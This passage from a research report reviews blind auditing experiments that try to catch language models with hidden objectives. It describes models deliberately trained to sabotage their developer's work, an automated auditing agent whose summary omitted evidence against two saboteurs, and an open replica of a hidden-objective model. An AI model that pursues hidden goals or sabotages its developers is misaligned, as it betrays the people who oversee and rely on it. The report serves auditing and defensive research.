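The features succeeded in some cases where this search failed. When the researchers searched with examples of the odd behaviour, such as a conversation in which the model put chocolate in a recipe, they usually found nothing useful, even though the relevant features were active on those examples. But the researchers already knew the answer when they made this comparison, and an auditor who did not might never think of the successful queries. The researchers conclude that such methods can help auditors in principle, but that they would need more blind experiments to be confident of this.

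Those experiments would need 84 teams to detect a rise in success from 40% to 70%. If each team spent ten researcher-hours, as Team 3 did, that would be 840 hours of expert work. Time to discovery may be a more sensitive measure than success alone, but in this exercise it ranged from 1.5 to 31 researcher-hours with the same tools, so a handful of teams would still not be enough.

The exercise also had no healthy model, so it could not test whether teams would raise false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) added this check in a second blind test at Anthropic. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and included two without this training. One auditor, who does the same job in the company's real audits, had two hours to judge all five with help from an automated auditing agent.

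The auditor judged all five models correctly, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin toss. The agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its overall summary had left out the evidence against the other two, which the auditor found by reading the conversations the agent had scored as most suspicious. The test shows how to count false alarms, but it had one auditor and no feature browser, so it doesn't show whether a browser would help.

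Other researchers can now repeat part of the first exercise. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released an open copy of the model with the hidden objective, as a testbed for comparing auditing methods. This supplies one of the standard tasks that Wu and colleagues' interviewees said were missing. But the objective is public, so experts who have read about it can no longer audit this model blind. A new comparison with human experts would need models with new objectives, kept secret until the last team had finished.
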